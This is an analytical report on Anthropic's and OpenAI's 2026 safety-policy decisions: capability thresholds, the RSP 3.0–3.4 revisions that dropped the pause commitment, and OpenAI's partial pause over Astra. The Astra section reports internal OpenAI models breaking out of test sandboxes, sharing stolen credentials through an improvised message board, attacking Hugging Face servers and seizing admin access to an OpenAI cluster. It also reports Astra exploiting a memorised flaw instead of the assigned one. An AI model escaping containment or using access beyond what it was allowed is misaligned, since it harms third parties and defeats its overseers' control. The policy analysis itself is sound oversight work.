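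As with Opus 4, version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that the model was safely below the threshold. A "gray zone" does not seem to meet that requirement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its system for deciding this "has broken down". In the second part, he doubted that the process would reliably give the right answer for the next generation of models.

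In practice, though, Anthropic did most of what the trigger would have required. Opus 4.6 was already under ASL-3 security, and Anthropic had prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, written to the standard of the affirmative case. It published the report on 10 February, a few days after the launch. It had promised such reports when it released Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult judgement about capabilities. Ruling out AI R&D-4 did spare Anthropic from having to show that the model was well short of AI R&D-5, for which its tests were still preliminary.

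### Mythos Preview and the capability index

Anthropic had changed the threshold by the time it assessed Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners. The outcome no longer depended on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective from 2 April, a model met the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress through automation, for example by doubling its pace. The nearest successor to AI R&D-4 was a category for sabotage risk, which Anthropic applied to Mythos Preview and believed would include several earlier models.

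Anthropic still surveyed its staff on this question. Of 18 respondents, one thought Mythos Preview was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had before, but it did not follow up this time. The share of higher answers before any follow-up was about the same as for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was much more capable, so a survey like this is a poor way to tell when a model is approaching a threshold.

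Anthropic also introduced a new measure, adapted from the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. It estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so it can compare models that took different benchmarks. Anthropic's version used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Anthropic plotted the scores of its best models over time, fitted one line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and divided the later slope by the earlier. A ratio above 1 means progress has sped up.

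The ratio was 2.00 if the second line began at Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.86 at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 at Opus 4.6, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. The last figure depends on a single step between two models, and few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Still, all three figures suggest that progress sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, estimated that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months and raised the possibility that a faster trend had begun.

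Anthropic had explained that this measure could rule the threshold out, because without any overall acceleration there could hardly be acceleration caused by AI. Since the index did show acceleration, Anthropic had to argue that AI had not caused a doubling. It gave four reasons:

- The people involved said that the gains it could identify came from human research, with little help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but could not publish the details.
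- The slope reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any help from AI had come from earlier models.
- Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but by Anthropic's estimate this less than doubled overall progress, because research also needs computing power. Doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.
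- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic looked into them. It admitted that it had followed up only the positive claims.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research disputed the second and third reasons. It objected first that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "four times" meant. Employees might do the same tasks four times faster, or the company might gain as much as if everyone in it worked four times faster. The second would be far more significant, because a company also spends time on tasks that AI barely helps with, and on low-value tasks that it would skip without AI. Redwood Research guessed that the figure in the second sense was about 1.55.

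It also set out how it would convert faster staff into faster AI progress. If staff work L times faster and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of about L^0.55. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to this kind of research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓. It also considered exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the table shows the results for all three.

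| Exponent for staff speed | AI progress if staff are 4× faster | Staff speed needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.75× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |

Anthropic's estimate implies that staff would have to be about 40 times as productive before progress doubled, well above every figure in the last column. Anthropic may have assumed that computing power limits research more severely, but it did not publish its calculation. At the highest exponent, a true fourfold speed-up would already have crossed the threshold. Redwood Research doubted that the speed-up was real, and its own guess of a 1.55-fold speed-up would make progress less than 20% faster. Redwood's figures therefore support Anthropic's conclusion that the threshold was not crossed, but they undermine the argument Anthropic gave for it.

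It called the point about earlier models "backward", because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, the stronger one should cause more. This objection seems right. Anthropic's point shows that the slope did not measure what Mythos Preview would contribute, but it gives no reason to expect a small contribution.

Anthropic ruled the threshold out mainly because its Responsible Scaling Officer, after talking to staff and watching them use the model, judged that it was not close to replacing them. In one published example, the model reran identical code about 160 times to try to get a lucky measurement. In another, it gave two contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own interface worked before a user asked it to run the test that settled the question. An outside evaluation found that the model rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished research project,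 compared with two for Opus 4.6, but was poor at judging its own ideas. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Later evidence gives the conclusion some support. In June, Anthropic reported that the next model, Mythos 5, was still well below its human engineers at AI research and that it was on the expected trendline. METR's testing was consistent with this.

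### Telling a fair reinterpretation from a convenient one

A developer's reasons for discounting a result may be sound or merely convenient. Readers can judge which by asking whether the developer set the cut-off and gave its reasons before seeing the result, whether it would have accepted the same reasons if the result had gone the other way, and whether outsiders saw the data.

Anthropic's treatment of the automated tests does well on these criteria. It set the cut-offs beforehand, and when it released Opus 4.5 it had already described the tests as "early proxies" that models were starting to outgrow. According to its policy's changelog, Anthropic dropped fixed evaluations in favour of a broader argument in October 2024, partly because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. It was also reasonable to treat passing and failing differently, since only failure was meant to be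 conclusive. However, setting the tests aside left Anthropic with less evidence and did not show that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

A change to another test in the same system card is harder to judge. The test was a trial of whether the model could help experts write a laboratory protocol for a virus. Anthropic had planned to treat an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning. It lowered this to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger, and said the new figure better reflected the obstacles in real laboratory work. It counts in Anthropic's favour that the change did not affect the verdict, since the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors. But Anthropic published the change together with the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made the change before seeing them.

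The survey was a poor way to rule out the threshold because it had no cut-off, and Anthropic explained away the higher answers only after seeing them. Anthropic questioned the five people whose answers suggested danger, but apparently did not ask the other eleven whether they had imagined too difficult a threshold. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have avoided this one-sided follow-up by deciding beforehand to contact everyone whose answers were inconsistent, whether or not those answers suggested danger.

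The evidence for the index argument is mixed. *Anthropic RSP 3.1 업데이트*, an unsigned Korean article, reports that the April revision clarified whether the threshold concerned researchers' productivity or the growth of AI capabilities overall. Staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, so the choice between these two measures could have decided the outcome. The revision also took effect in the same month as the assessment. But the older policy supports Anthropic's reading, because in 2025 it already defined AI R&D-5 by the pace of AI progress and required the model to be able to cause the acceleration.

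Anthropic was less consistent about what the index could show. It would have taken a steady trend as reassurance, yet it dismissed a rising one partly because the index measures past progress. If that objection is sound, a steady trend could not have ruled out the threshold for Mythos Preview either. Anthropic also allowed for the possibility that a human breakthrough can make AI's contribution look larger than it is, but not that a shortage of computing power could hide that contribution.

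Outsiders saw some of the data in both cases. METR received the survey questions for Opus 4.6 a month after the model's release. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing. For Mythos Preview, METR and Epoch AI tested the model before release, and Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail about the human research behind the gains. Anthropic did not publish the productivity question it had asked its staff, so Redwood Research had to guess what the staff meant by their answers.

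## Anthropic's 2026 policy revision: removing the pause commitment

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published its determination that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy containing that threshold with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer committed the company to stop training or releasing models when its safeguards fell short.

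### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

At the start of version 2.2, Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the promise to the first version in 2023.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the pause commitment with two lists of measures. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second covers measures that every frontier developer ought to take, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic moved the old policy's most demanding requirements to the second list.

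| Danger | Version 2.2 required | Version 3.0, Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0, recommended to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices making known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Protections at least as robust as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Sabotage by AI systems | An affirmative case, once a model reached AI R&D-4 | An account of capabilities, monitoring and risk in regular reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
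| AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security | Security research, central logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better in-house testing for jailbreaks | A strong argument that covers state-backed thieves and malicious insiders, probably with security near level 4 of RAND's five |

Anthropic also dropped the rule that had decided the Opus 4 case, which required it to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under version 3.0, a model reaches the automated-research threshold only when Anthropic determines that it has. For a model in the "gray zone" that Anthropic described around Opus 4.6, the new policy calls for a discussion in a report instead of the stronger safeguards called for under the old one.

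Anthropic's remaining duties are mostly procedural. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the danger, discloses noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge. Anthropic must also keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, protect staff who report breaches, and commission an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures.

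Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes its goals as public targets and "not hard commitments". One of the first was to launch ambitious research projects on security. By 2 April it had recorded that goal as achieved and replaced it with more detailed ones. That is reasonable progress for five weeks. But a company can meet such a goal by starting a project, whereas the old policy required adequate security.

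### The commitments about competitors

The only duties to delay that survive are in an appendix on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic must delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can. The duty lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
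- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match the competitors' protections, and delay until it does.

The appendix also commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though not necessarily to delay in the meantime.

Neither duty to delay applies in a very likely situation, where Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. For example, two competitors might be three months behind Anthropic, and one of them might have poor safeguards. The duties also don't apply if Anthropic cannot tell how careful a competitor is, and Anthropic conceded that it would often lack the information to know which scenario it was in. Under the appendix, uncertainty about competitors therefore counts in favour of carrying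 on, whereas under version 2.2 Anthropic's uncertainty about its own model counted in favour of safeguards.

The older promise also had an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

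OpenAI's escape clause, section 4.3 of its 2025 framework, is closer to that footnote than to the new appendix. The clause has three conditions: overall risk must not meaningfully increase, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the competitor and share information to support that claim. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, so it has to keep its safeguards if it does not know what a competitor is doing.

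A developer can meet the last condition merely by being slightly more careful than a reckless competitor. Anthropic's policy has stricter approval requirements for such reasoning than OpenAI's. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. At OpenAI, the leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.

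### Anthropic's reasons

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic reviewed what it had hoped since 2023 that the policy would achieve. It had wanted the policy to force its own staff to build safeguards in time, to set an example for other companies to copy, and to persuade governments and competitors to act together once a model reached the policy's thresholds. It had expected that no company could build some of the later safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed.

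Anthropic judged that the first two of its hopes for the policy had largely come true. The policy had led it to develop the classifiers that guarded Opus 4, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The third hope had mostly failed. Test results near the thresholds were too ambiguous to convince anyone outside the company. Biology was the clearest example, because models passed most of the quick tests, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. The US government had also moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone in these conditions, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence.

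Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough that it could easily comply. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have defeated the purpose of the policy. That counts in Anthropic's favour, since few outsiders would have noticed.

Still, the argument supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. An exception for cases where reckless competitors would overtake a company that pauses would address that worry, and version 2.2 already had one. Anthropic wrote that the situation it covered "has not yet arisen". To show how hard the higher standards were to meet, Anthropic cited RAND's level 5 security, which RAND considers impossible at present. But Anthropic's own recommendation for the automated-research threshold is roughly level 4. Ambiguous tests are a real problem, but the old policy dealt with them by applying the safeguards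 when in doubt. Anthropic did that in May 2025 and reported that the burden was reasonable, though it feared that the next set of safeguards would be far more burdensome.

### Was it a broken promise?

Oliver Habryka reported that Anthropic staff had told him the policy bound the company. Outsiders can't check exactly what the staff said, but they had good grounds for saying this in Anthropic's published texts. Anthropic itself used the word "commitment", even when it loosened other parts of the policy. In its log of the October 2024 changes, it described a more flexible approach that kept "our commitment not to train or deploy models" unless it had adequate safeguards.

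People may also have acted on the promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asked them to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had attracted them, so that those companies would copy it. A company that recruits this way can hardly treat its safety policy as a private plan.

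One reply is that the policy always allowed amendment, and Anthropic called it a living document from the start. Under its rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. By the most literal standard, this is a complete defence, because Anthropic didn't break the old promise while it was in force.

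The defence is much weaker when judged by what people had been led to expect. A power to amend establishes who may change the text, but not which parts are likely to survive. Until 2026 Anthropic had changed thresholds, tests and security requirements while restating the central promise, so a reader could fairly conclude that the amendments were about how to keep that promise. Similarly, a bank that reserves the right to alter its terms may change its fees without surprising anyone, but customers could rightly complain if it stopped returning deposits.

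A promise that is hard to withdraw can influence a company's behaviour even if the company is free to withdraw it. Critics therefore go too far if they argue that a rule which a company can withdraw as soon as it becomes burdensome was never a commitment. Anthropic accepted a burden under the policy in 2025, when it built classifiers and more than 100 security controls for a model it had not found to be over the threshold. Withdrawing the commitment was also hard, because the board had to approve the change and Anthropic had to defend it in public.

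The criticism is more persuasive if it is confined to the pause. Anthropic kept the parts of the policy that it could manage and withdrew the part that might have halted its main business, before that part had been tested. Its record under the old policy therefore shows that it would build safeguards to a deadline, but gives little reason to think it would have stopped training if it had missed one.

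### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, includes a log of the changes. None of the four revisions restored a general duty to pause. In version 3.1 Anthropic made clear that it remained free to pause, and Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider" doing so even where the appendix on competitors does not require it. This statement is a useful guide to Anthropic's intentions, but nothing Anthropic did could breach it.

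The threshold for automated AI research changed most.

| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold through faster progress |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| 3.1, April | Anthropic observes or expects twice the progress it would expect without significant help from AI; automation plausibly explains much of the doubling; the trend "could lead to" greater acceleration |
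| 3.4, July | Twice that rate, and also twice the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models; the trend "seems likely to lead to" greater acceleration |

Progress in AI compounds, so doubling its rate squares the annual growth factor rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Two years of such progress in one would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

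The July wording is harder to meet. Suppose a company would expect one unit of progress a year without AI, and its best sustained pace without AI was 1.3 units. With AI, it now achieves 2.2. That is more than double the expected rate, so it meets that part of the April test, but under the July text it would need 2.6, double its best sustained pace without AI. Anthropic explained that it had been asked about a case in which AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it down, so the overall pace stayed level. It decided that this should not count because the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement.

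That aim is coherent, and Anthropic stated it openly. But if AI systems do most of the research, their human supervisors may stop understanding it, even when progress is no faster than before. The policy partly addresses this danger under its separate category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where Anthropic promises to describe the risk and its monitoring.

The other revisions had mixed effects. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model met it if it could significantly help a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of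 COVID-19. Because the threshold now requires more expertise but less potential damage, it may be easier or harder to meet depending on which of these a model falls short on.

Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to show the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited the material's sensitivity and the company's growth. In February it had presented the wide internal readership as a check on excessive redaction, so the change weakened that check somewhat. In return, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version.

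### The risk report of August 2026

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. In it, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

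Based on the report, Anthropic said that no pause was needed. Under the old policy, that conclusion would have depended on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the matching safeguards were ready, whereas under the new one the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh the remaining risk against the benefits and publish their reasons. No particular finding in the report could have obliged them to stop, except in the narrow cases set out in the appendix on competitors.

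The difference mattered for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that the report put the acceleration of AI progress at "less than a factor of 2", while the evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. If a year would otherwise bring ninefold growth, as in Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would make it about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last day the report covered. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it probably had not.

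Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to show that its models were safely short of doubling the pace of progress. It used a different baseline, the average pace from 2018 to early 2024, so the figure of 1.97 does not carry over exactly. Even so, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have met that requirement in August. If it could not, it would have needed at least ASL-4 security, and under the policy's opening promise it could not have trained or deployed the models without that security. The February revision therefore probably made a practical difference within six months.

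The new policy did better at producing information. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to an admission in the chapter on chemical and biological weapons that the classifiers Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 in May 2025 had not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The protections described at the launch of Opus 4 were less complete than they had appeared. It is less clear whether the gap broke version 2.2, because the ASL-3 standard allowed access controls and monitoring instead of full safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users. That depends on whether the contractors belonged to either group and how closely Anthropic monitored them.

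Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be worth much, but after reading this one admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong and praised Anthropic for revealing alarming facts it could have withheld. The old policy might have forced a stop in August, but there is no sign that it would have revealed the contractor problem.

### A threshold met in November

Less than three months later, Anthropic determined that it had reached the automated-research threshold. On 2 November it wrote, in a filing for its sale of shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the same filing it warned that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing. On 10 November it amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reported. It based the determination on its overall rate of progress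 and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had assessed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as probably below the threshold.

Anthropic deserves some credit for counting progress it expected as well as progress it had observed, as the policy allowed, before the benchmarks had settled the question. It had resolved a similar doubt the other way with Opus 4.6. But outsiders cannot judge the forecast, because Anthropic did not identify the future models or publish the acceleration it expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

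The consequences are just as hard to establish. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold consists of security research, logging, testing and reporting, most of which it had already begun. The duties to delay apply if Anthropic has a highly capable model or "will imminently develop" one. Since Anthropic based its determination on expected models, the phrase may cover them, but that depends on when Anthropic expects to develop them, which it has not said. Whether the duties apply also depends on how close its competitors are and how good their safeguards are. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

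Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The delay was to last six weeks, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei as ready to extend it if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. In his essay, Amodei still rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and called for laws to limit the speed of the whole industry.

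This voluntary withholding is the best evidence so far for Anthropic's claim that it would hold back models without a rule requiring it to. Anthropic publicly explained the delay by citing safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and did not present it as required by the research threshold. The company chose what to delay and for how long, and the delay ends when the company itself is satisfied. The delay may also have cost Anthropic little, at least in investors' eyes. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

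### When a developer changes its rules

A change made near a trigger deserves more suspicion than one made long before it, and a change made afterwards deserves even more. Once the trigger has been met, loosening the rule releases the developer from an existing obligation. If the developer has already broken the rule, changing it can make the breach look like a problem with how the rule was written.

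| Revision | Main change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research | Long before |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Extended the interval between tests from three months to six | After Anthropic had missed the old deadline |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the duty to define the next safety level in advance | Near, seven weeks before Opus 4 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from ASL-3 security | Near, or after the trigger had fired, depending on an unpublished date |
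| 3.0, February 2026 | Removed the pause commitment | Near |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Redefined the automated-research threshold | Near |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the Trust powers over outside review | No threshold affected |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel weapons | Uncertain, since Anthropic's evidence on biology was ambiguous |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Made the automated-research threshold harder to meet | Near, and possibly after the crossing |

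The missed deadline in 2024 was the least serious of these cases, though its timing was the most suspicious. Anthropic itself disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and argued that the short interval led to rushed work. The delay did no obvious harm. Anthropic also admitted that some tests had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy required, and then dropped the fixed margin.

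Version 3.0 is the clearest case of a change made near a trigger, because Anthropic described it that way. Anthropic wrote that models had "clearly approached" some thresholds and that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher ones. Acting then was more honest than waiting for a breach. But Anthropic already knew that it might be unable to implement the next safeguards, so it chose the new rule knowing whom the rule would constrain.

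The timing of the July revision looks worse. The revision made the threshold harder to meet and took effect on 8 July, a week before the date by which METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it. Nothing published shows that Anthropic revised the threshold to avoid crossing it, and Anthropic made its November determination under the stricter wording. If Anthropic rewrites that threshold or its consequences again, it would be the first time it had clearly done so after a trigger was met.

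## OpenAI's Astra in August and September 2026: a partial pause, then release with safeguards

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before any model had clearly tested it. OpenAI still had one in August 2026, when it concluded it could not rule out the highest level of hacking capability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It stopped some of its training, continued the rest under tighter controls, and released Astra less than four weeks later.

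### What the framework required

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is that it can, without human guidance, find zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) and turn them into working attacks of every level of severity on many well-protected critical systems. The second is that it can devise new kinds of attack on well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

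In the thresholds table of its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It did not make clear whether the halt covered only the model in question or also its successors. "Specified" could mean published or just written down inside the company. Read literally, the clause also allowed OpenAI to end the halt by describing adequate controls before it had built any.

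Other parts of the framework are milder. In section 4.2, OpenAI requires Critical models to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development", and does not mention a halt. In the same section, it tells the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who review the evidence, to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In section 4.4, OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" the threshold, so it had some duties before any formal determination.

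OpenAI also wrote in section 4.4 that it expected to update the framework before any model got this far, which explains why the document has an appendix of safeguards and security practices for High models but none for Critical ones. Even the High standard was loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on a forum, said that for misuse "it's very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI had promised to halt until it specified a Critical standard, but it had still not published the update when Astra's results came in, so nobody outside the company had seen one.

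### From the July incident to the September release

In July 2026, OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of the isolated environments where the company was testing their hacking ability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to the released GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate copies of the model, working as agents on different tasks, improvised a message board and used it to share stolen credentials and methods of attack. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

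OpenAI noticed the activity that day and linked it to Hugging Face the next. It then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and cleared the affected workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI announced this on 7 August and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security controls, while those that did continued. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the model's weights and more monitoring.

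On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and the hold on its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. It also wrote that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. The press used the stronger word "rewriting", as in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI formally determined that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

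| What stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | Workload by workload |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's | After the incident; exact date unpublished | Two weeks later |
| The largest reinforcement-learning run | Before 18 August; exact date unpublished | 28 August |
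| Astra workloads that fell short of the new controls | 7 August | Workload by workload; many still paused on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Unpublished | Still on hold on 1 September |

Calling all this "a pause" leaves much unclear. OpenAI has not published how much of its computing power stood idle, or how much of Astra's training met the new controls and never stopped. It is also unclear whether the largest run had begun before it was paused. In August OpenAI called it "planned", which suggests that it had not, but in September OpenAI wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had previously paused. Delaying a run may cost a company about as much as interrupting one, but only an interruption stops training that is already under way.

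OpenAI reported that the pauses came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, so that the pause would delay that work least.

### Which pauses the trigger caused

OpenAI has described the cause of the two-week pause in different ways. On 18 August it said it was slowing down because of both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, and listed the pause as part of that slowdown. On 26 August it included delays to its frontier reinforcement-learning runs among its responses to the incident. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its training infrastructure.

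After the August announcement, journalists gave different reasons for the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked it to the incident, while SiliconANGLE described it as OpenAI's response to its discovery about Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gave both reasons.

The dates make the incident the more likely cause of the pause. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause as though it was over. If it was, it had begun by 4 August, and OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until 6 August. Early test results may have influenced the last days of the pause, but they can hardly have started it.

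The pause of 7 August is much easier to attribute to the threshold. OpenAI cited the framework, limited the pause to Astra, and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, whereas its rule for other capable models covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations. But it was already building many of the required controls because of what had happened in July. The threshold and the July events probably both contributed to the hold on the largest run. OpenAI said the run was for future versions of Astra and that it wanted a safer training environment for them, and either event would have given it reason to want one.

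If OpenAI had never written a Critical threshold, it would very likely still have paused reinforcement learning after its models attacked another company, and secured its research clusters. It might not have paused so many Astra workloads or monitored all of them. The trigger therefore seems to have added a narrower pause, for one model, to a broader one that OpenAI would have made anyway.

The incident also casts some doubt on whether Astra was the first model to reach the threshold. OpenAI called Astra the first model it was "designating at this level", but the internal model behind the July attack had discovered zero-days and combined them to break into another company's live systems without human direction. That is close to the second route to Critical. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a hardened target in the sense it meant, or that the attack depended on many agents pooling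 their work over several days. However, its framework covers important agents used only internally, and its account of the incident includes no determination for this model. OpenAI did quarantine the model's weights, which may have been as strict as anything the Critical clause would have required.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI distrusted this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw it had memorised. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws)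 in the process.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives other comparisons with Sol, including tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code, with four attempts at each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kinds OpenAI uses around its models | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
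| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attack scenarios, at least once each | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

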